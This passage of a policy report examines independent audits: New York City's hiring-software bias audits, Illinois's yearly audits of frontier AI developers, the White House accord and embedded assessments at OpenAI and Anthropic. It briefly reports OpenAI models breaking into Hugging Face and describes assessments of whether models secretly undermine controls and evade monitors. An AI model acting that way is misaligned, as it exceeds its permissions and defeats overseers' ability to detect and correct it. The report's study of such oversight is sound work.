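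All 32 companies had already published audits, because DCWP took their names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so the review could not have caught an employer that published nothing. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to look for any. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted.

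DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their software. It declined to search for violations without first receiving a complaint, citing limited resources. For the same reason, it declined to fully investigate the 17 possible violations the state had found, so nobody has established how many of them were real.

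### Changes since the Comptroller's report

The law seems to have changed little. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still presented the original law and rule. In June, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described significant gaps in enforcement. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes two proposed state bills that would let applicants sue both employers and the developers of hiring software.

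A December 2025 change to New York State's human rights law may matter more. The law now expressly recognises claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer meant no harm. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that this makes it riskier to keep using software after a bad audit. By contrast, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

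### What an audit costs

Employers usually pay for the audits, though some vendors commission one of their own product to reassure customers. Few auditors publish prices. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, lists his firm's fees as $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three, and says that large firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complicated work. SOMA advertises an audit for $9,000. Elmquist (2023), writing for a company that sells hiring software, reports one manager's recollection that a technology firm with about 60,000 employees expected to pay about $100,000 for two audits a year, one more than the law requires.

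The audit fee doesn't include the time staff spend finding and cleaning data, but the cheapest audit costs less than two days of fines at the higher rate. The fee is probably a minor reason for a large employer to avoid the law, and a bigger reason is what the audit might reveal.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Local Law 144 applies only to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rule, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion.

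Suppose two companies rank applicants with the same program. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight and interviews and references 30% each, so the law covers it. The other gives interviews 40% and the score 30%, so it needs no audit. An applicant cannot see the difference, and an employer can leave the law's scope by changing how it describes its hiring process.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Those who had followed the drafting said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for the law's narrow definition of the software it covers. Wright and colleagues would instead have the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it.

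### Enforcement waits for people who cannot know

Complaints come only from people who suspect a violation. The notice tells applicants that software will assess them, so an employer that skips it also removes the main reason anyone would complain.

Sources disagree on whether the law lets DCWP start investigations on its own. Wright and colleagues say it doesn't. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, the city could start looking for violations without passing a new law.

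### The calculation misses much of the bias

The audits don't cover disability or age, and auditors may skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 2% rule often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

For software that scores people, comparing the shares of men and women above the median can also miss disparities among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for women at the interview stage is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, which the published audit would not show.

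Missing data add to the uncertainty about these ratios. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced and the ratio was 0.8. If there were also 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and all were women, the ratio would be 0.67 if none of them advanced (a selection rate of 40 ÷ 120) and 1 if all of them did. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

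Some audits barely tested the software. Employers without enough records may use "test data", and DCWP set no standards for it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores usually make the groups look similar, whatever the software does. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group. Auditors evidently disagreed about which group to compare the others with.

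Selectively chosen data are harder to spot. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows from a client's records that "would give stellar results", but said they would never do so.

### A bad result requires no action

Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using software that gets a ratio of 0.3, provided the employer publishes the number. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the published number could help someone sue. An employer with a bad result may therefore choose to withhold it and accept a small risk of a city fine.

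There are signs that employers withhold audits with bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Some employers do publish bad results, and 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. But nobody can use the published audits to estimate how biased hiring software is in general, or whether the law has reduced discrimination.

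### The case for the law

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless", according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. The law's defenders answer that somebody had to go first. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but improves the ones that follow.

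The law created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, and some auditors said that clients who came for the required calculation went on to review their use of AI more broadly. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers ask whether they need the software. The company that stopped using it for New York jobs is one example, though its human recruiters might be more or less biased than the software.

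The public record is the more convincing achievement. Because employers had to publish their audits, outsiders could find the random test data and the impossible ratios, and the state's auditors could recheck DCWP's finding of one problem among 32 companies, which might otherwise have gone unchallenged.

### Which weaknesses could recur in security audits

Waiting for complaints would probably work even worse for security. Rejected applicants at least know they were rejected, but people outside an AI company can't tell if it guards its model weights badly. A regulator would have to check for itself or rely on employees to speak up.

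An audit can also be too narrow. New York's rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). A security law that required only "an audit" would leave the same decisions open. An auditor could then confirm that all staff use multifactor login without checking whether an intruder could copy a model's weights from a server, and a company could steer the auditor towards its best-protected building.

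Bad audit results are more likely to stay hidden in security, where secrecy also protects against attackers. But secrecy would prevent the kind of outside rechecking that exposed the problems in New York. Giving the full report to a regulator would preserve some of that scrutiny, if the regulator had the staff to read it critically.

The loophole over coverage is easier to avoid in audits of frontier AI developers. Whether hiring software "substantially assists" a decision depends on how an employer privately uses it, and the law might cover thousands of employers. Few companies build frontier models, and a law can define them by revenue and computing power, as Illinois's law requiring yearly audits of frontier developers does. A regulator could then list these companies and see which had not filed an audit.

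New York also made the buyer responsible for software that someone else built, because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors often resisted handing over the data the audits required. A frontier developer holds the records about its own model, so it cannot blame a vendor for withholding them. But if a law required the makers of the hypothetical dental email assistant to audit the model they rent, they would depend on a vendor for data, as New York's employers do.

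## Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, and the audits start in 2028. The law mostly follows earlier laws in California and New York, and the yearly audit is its main addition. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the Illinois requirement unique, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

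### Which companies must comply

Illinois's law covers companies based on their training computation and revenue, so its scope is clearer than that of New York City's hiring law.

A frontier developer is any person or organisation outside government that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a safety framework and an audit. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new frontier model. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that only a handful of companies currently qualify as large.

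Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can also improve by using more computing power while it answers, which the Illinois total does not count. A very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is also not a frontier model under the law.

Each year, large developers must also give the state's emergency management agency a statement listing their owners and contacts. The agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone can check whether each one has published an audit.

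### When each duty begins

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the framework and audit requirements start later. Law firms disagree about the dates. National Law Review says that incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protections begin in 2028, but the text of the Act does not support this.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Yearly statements to the state; incident reports; transparency reports on new models; summaries of risks from internal use; whistleblower protections; a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
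| January 1, 2028 | Safety frameworks and yearly audits |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the state's first yearly report on incidents |

Confusion about the Act's effective date may come from a late amendment. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* describes the amendment as moving the date from 2027 to 2028, but the signed Act delays only some duties.

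A company that first qualifies as large after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public reports could appear late in 2028 or in 2029.

### What the framework must contain

The framework must explain how the company manages "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that its model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

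The company must cover ten topics, including the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering and theft by insiders or outsiders.

The Act doesn't define "unreleased". The word probably covers any weights that the company has not made public, including those of a model it sells over the internet. A company could argue that it covers only the weights of models not yet on sale, which would leave out some of the weights most worth stealing.

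The Act also sets no minimum level of protection. A company could aim to stop only amateurs, the lowest of RAND's five security levels, and still meet the requirement to describe its practices.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Because that part requires the company to follow its own framework, much of the auditor's work is checking whether the company has done what it said it would. Incident reports to the state and whistleblower protections are in other parts of the Act, so the audit doesn't have to cover them.

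The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. Financial auditors similarly examine how a company produces its accounts as well as whether the figures are right.

The company must provide everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

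Illinois does not license auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply if a company skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect these penalties. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

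### From a promise to an audit finding

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having two authorised employees approve every copy of unreleased weights before it leaves the main servers. Staff make 40 copies in 2028. Two people approve 37 of them, but only one approves the other three because a colleague is unreachable during an outage.

An audit of this promise might go as follows:

1. The auditor finds the promise in the published framework and checks that the company's internal rules match it.
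2. The auditor compares the servers' record of copies with the record of approvals and finds the three exceptions.
3. Staff explain the outage, and the auditor decides whether the exceptions are a "material" deviation from the framework.
4. If they are, the auditor's report must describe and explain them. It might recommend having a third employee on call to approve copies.

The auditor could still conclude that the company "substantially complied", because it followed the rule 92.5% of the time. The Act does not specify how many exceptions are too many. The attorney general could seek a penalty for the three copies whatever the auditor concluded.

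A clean result would also give little evidence that the rule is strong enough, since an intruder who controls the server could bypass the approval requirement. The auditor may raise this weakness when assessing internal controls, but the Act does not require the company to meet a higher standard than the one it chose.

The company risks a penalty for breaking a precise promise, which gives it a reason to make a vaguer one. If its framework had mentioned only "appropriate access controls", the same three copies might not have counted as a deviation. The main limit on vagueness is the Act's requirement that the framework describe the company's practices, which an extremely vague framework might not meet.

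The company could also weaken the promise before the next audit, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What the public and the state can read

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

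In the hypothetical case, the public version might show that the auditor found exceptions to an access rule, but with the number of copies and the names of the servers blacked out. Readers could not tell whether there had been three exceptions or 30.

State officials may not see much more of the audit report than the public does. The Act requires the company to send them only the redacted copy, although National Law Review says that they receive the full report. If officials ask for access to the report, the company may still redact it. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to hold some, but it does not give officials a clear right to demand one.

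This is a serious weakness, because state auditors could recheck New York City's findings only by reading what employers had published. It would help if the auditor publicly confirmed that the company's summary is fair, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

### Four levels of assurance

The Act does not specify how deeply the auditor must investigate. Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make differences in audit depth visible.

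| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor can detect | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, tested with its safeguards on and off; written statements from the company; some key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Inner workings of key systems; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
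| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, systems and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An Illinois audit could resemble either level. The detailed assessment of internal controls suggests AAL-2, but a company and its auditor might decide that a few weeks of reading and interviews, as in AAL-1, is enough.

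### The same promise at AAL-1 and AAL-2

At AAL-1, the hypothetical developer's auditor would read the rule on copying weights, interview the head of security and perhaps obtain a signed statement that staff follow the rule. This would reveal an obvious mismatch, such as an internal policy that requires only one approval. It would probably miss the three exceptions, because the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. An AAL-1 audit also focuses on a single AI system and might barely examine how the company stores its weights.

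At AAL-2, the auditor would look at records of what staff did. The result would then depend on how many records the auditor examined. If the auditor picked ten of the 40 copies at random, the chance of missing all three exceptions would be

(30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.41

or 41%. With 20 copies, the chance would fall to about 12%. Checking all 40 would be easy in this case, but a large company has thousands of records on many different rules.

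An AAL-2 audit would still miss a copy that left no record. If an engineer connected a drive directly to a server and switched off the logging, the approval records would show nothing wrong. An auditor at this level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the areas examined are typical of the rest.

### Why the top two levels are not ready

To rule out unrecorded copies, an auditor needs confidence that the company has disclosed everything important. Brundage and colleagues consider this extremely difficult, partly because someone can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor would also have to find any secret training runs by accounting for the company's computing power, which nobody can yet do reliably.

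Monitoring has to continue after the auditor leaves, since a company can switch off a safeguard in moments. But checking that safeguards are still in place often requires the information that the company most needs to protect. Cryptography may help. For example, a "zero-knowledge proof" lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but current methods need too much computation for practical use on frontier models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested another way of running confidential evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

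In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Illinois therefore could not sensibly have required either level from the start.

### How quickly a yearly report goes out of date

Suppose the hypothetical developer publishes its audit in March 2029 and moves its weights to a new data centre in April, but staff forget to connect the new servers to the approval system. Until the next audit, the public report would still describe a rule that no longer worked. The company would not have to announce the change, because the wording of its framework would not have changed.

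Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. They would review management, safety culture and general security once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor fast-changing features such as a model's settings. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and expire when they changed.

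By this standard, a yearly audit suits the two-person rule fairly well, if a change as large as a new data centre prompts another check. It suits model behaviour much less, because developers may update their models many times between audits. Illinois requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, but it doesn't require an auditor to check that report before release.

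### What the audits will cost

Illinois does not appear to have published an estimate of what the audits will cost. The prices in the table are estimates that Brundage and colleagues give "with very high uncertainty". A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a trivial share for the largest developers.

The fee may still exceed the maximum penalty for skipping an audit, $1 million for a first violation. A company that considered only fees and penalties might therefore skip the first audit. The $3 million limit for later violations makes skipping audits less attractive, and a company that openly broke the law could also lose customers.

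The audited large developers also pay the state's costs of administering the law, which the Illinois General Assembly told the emergency management agency to divide among them. Taxpayers should therefore bear little of the expense.

Staff time may cost more than the auditor's fee, because security engineers have to find records, answer questions and fix the problems the auditor finds. Nobody has published an estimate of the hours involved. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the legal duty begins, which would add to the early costs but might prevent an embarrassing first report.

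Audits also put developers' secrets at risk. An auditor who works for several developers might pass ideas between rivals, even by accident. Limiting the notes an auditor can keep reduces this risk, but if the auditor of the 40 copies could not keep a list of the ones examined, nobody could later repeat the check.

### Few auditors, and the wrong people paying them

Conventional security auditing is well established, but few people know how to assess the protection of model weights or the behaviour of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. They think auditors could probably cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but only by recruiting others, such as academic researchers and staff from large professional firms. The field could not immediately meet demand if every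 developer wanted an audit at the highest levels.

Many of the people best qualified to do these audits own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Illinois bans financial interests between the developer and the auditing organisation. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest that individual team members have, but the Act does not clearly disqualify those members.

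The small number of clients also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An organisation that worked only for frontier developers and charged them all the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many large developers. It could take on other kinds of work, but consulting for AI companies would create other conflicts of interest.

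In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor and may replace it every year. The state forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor can still expect to lose the next year's contract if its report is harsh. The collapses of Enron, a US energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, showed how badly financial auditing can fail when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

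### Accreditation, an overseer and other payers

Accreditation would test auditors' skills before they start work. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification, with additional ones for specialities such as information security. These qualifications would give a clearer meaning to Illinois's phrase "demonstrated competence", which the developer now interprets when it hires an auditor. The proposal would let people without the qualification do limited technical work, so that the requirement did not shrink the already small pool of auditors.

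But a skilled auditor can still go easy on a client. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit the US created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. An AI version would set standards, inspect finished audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could, for instance, send a second team to recheck the 40 copies and see whether they find the same three exceptions.

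Neither remedy changes who pays for the audits. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one. A levy would fit Illinois most easily because the state already collects fees from the same companies, though legislators would have to expand what the fees can be used for.

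An overseer for the auditors looks like the most valuable addition, because the public will see only redacted reports and needs someone with full access to check the auditors' work. But an overseer would be slow to set up, and conflicts of interest and box-ticking have persisted in US financial auditing since the PCAOB began overseeing it. Illinois did adopt one cheaper safeguard from finance, which is to require the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that this requirement improved financial audits.

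### Trade groups, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the case for a tougher law

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This concern is reasonable because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and according to Brundage and colleagues, no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough.

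According to CBS News, Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Legislators also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit. Checking a company against its own framework also reduces the problem, because the auditor does not have to decide how much security is enough, but the three exceptions to the two-person rule show that this does not eliminate the problem.

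The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and companies now have to reconcile three states' rules. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The Act lets developers follow a federal rule instead if the state judges it equivalent and it requires independent audits.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models grow more powerful. Both companies already publish safety frameworks, so the law may cost them less than it costs rivals that have done less, and their support is weak evidence that the law is demanding. But companies that want competitors to bear the same costs would also support it, and a requirement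 for every large developer reduces the advantage of being careless.

Those who consider the law too weak object mainly that it sets no minimum standard. Before Illinois acted, Brundage and colleagues observed that existing rules generally require companies to have a safety policy but seldom specify how good it must be, and that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague. Under such rules, a developer that promises little can pass its audit with worse security than a developer that fails for missing an ambitious target.

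Defenders of the law can answer that legislators are badly placed to write detailed security requirements for a technology that changes every few months. Published frameworks also let customers and journalists see which companies promise little, and the audits make it riskier for companies to break their promises. This answer is weaker the more the companies redact. Illinois could later require large developers to meet an outside standard, such as the one RAND is preparing for SL3, which would give auditors more definite requirements to check. The state's emergency management agency must use its yearly reports to recommend any changes it thinks the law needs. The first report is due by January 1, 2029.

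## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. In the meantime, the leading AI companies have voluntarily promised to let outsiders examine their work. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately pledged to let independent researchers work inside their offices.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

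President Trump and executives of SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It asks each company for four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
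2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), this was a change of direction from June, when he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

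The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
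| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord doesn't say when the auditors must finish, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive no report for a year without missing a deadline. It also names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

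The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards, which it writes itself. Illinois's auditors will also check companies largely against their own promises, but the state can fine a company that breaks them. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, so the public may never learn the result.

### Short pilots and two larger promises

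In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually while working in its offices. In most outside tests of frontier models, evaluators have only sent the model questions over the internet and studied its answers, which reveals little about how the company monitors the model or what it lets the model do inside the company.

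The older arrangements also gave companies considerable control over what evaluators published. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve its report.

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The assessors could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they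 had so much material that they left much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

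Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who work on site can have deeper access with less risk of leaks, because they can use the company's own guarded computers and leave sensitive files there. Like other audits, on-site evaluation still takes up staff time and can expose secrets. To protect them, companies can vet evaluators and require a "cooling-off period" before they work for a competitor.

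### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements mostly concern alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends. OpenAI said they would also support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

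| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including versions saved during training; training data; monitoring records | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after possible redactions |
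| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models and their working notes; selected tests and past results; safety cases | A report on released models only, after possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Internal models and systems, on terms described only as "deep access" | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Apollo Research's assignment is the most detailed. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their controls, that strong tests cannot provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If all four held, OpenAI would have fairly good grounds for trusting the models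 examined. If the last claim failed, the evidence for the others would be weaker, because models might have hidden their attempts.

METR can choose its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

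Transluce, a non-profit, is checking the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Its six weeks of access start in early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desks. The two plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

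Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will help debug training runs and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but the public should not trust it as much as an independent audit.

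### From a lunchtime remark to a published finding

The rules on staff and redactions matter most when an assessor learns something embarrassing to the company. For example, an OpenAI engineer might mention to an Apollo researcher over lunch that monitoring failed for a weekend while a model was working internally.

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer who was not selected approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who fears for their job might then decide not to talk.

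Even if the conversation goes ahead, Apollo cannot publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The monitoring records might show whether it is true. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

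If OpenAI withholds the records and declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo may tell the public that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what. These terms are better than those of METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out between July 21 and August 11. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

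Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If it found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in that model, it could tell the company and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive the full report. It could not tell the public, even though models can do harm outside the company while still in internal testing, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did.

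### "Employee-like access"

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read messages on Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. Interviews and messages are valuable because they reveal problems that an assessor would not have known to ask about.

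Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

The assessors agree with part of the criticism. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that continues, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion on some of its four claims.

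Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also accused the company of retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, employees who are allowed to speak to assessors may now be more careful about what they say.

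OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

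OpenAI's reply justifies starting small, and the assessors will see much that outsiders have not seen before. But the reply does not show that the company has kept Altman's promise, because the assessors work without Slack and with a list of approved colleagues, and no employee studying the same questions would face those limits. The agreements also do not fully match the accord, which calls for an outside auditor to assess whether a company's controls work. thezvi notes that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

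### Anthropic's broader pledge

Amodei promised evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding only because it was unfavourable.

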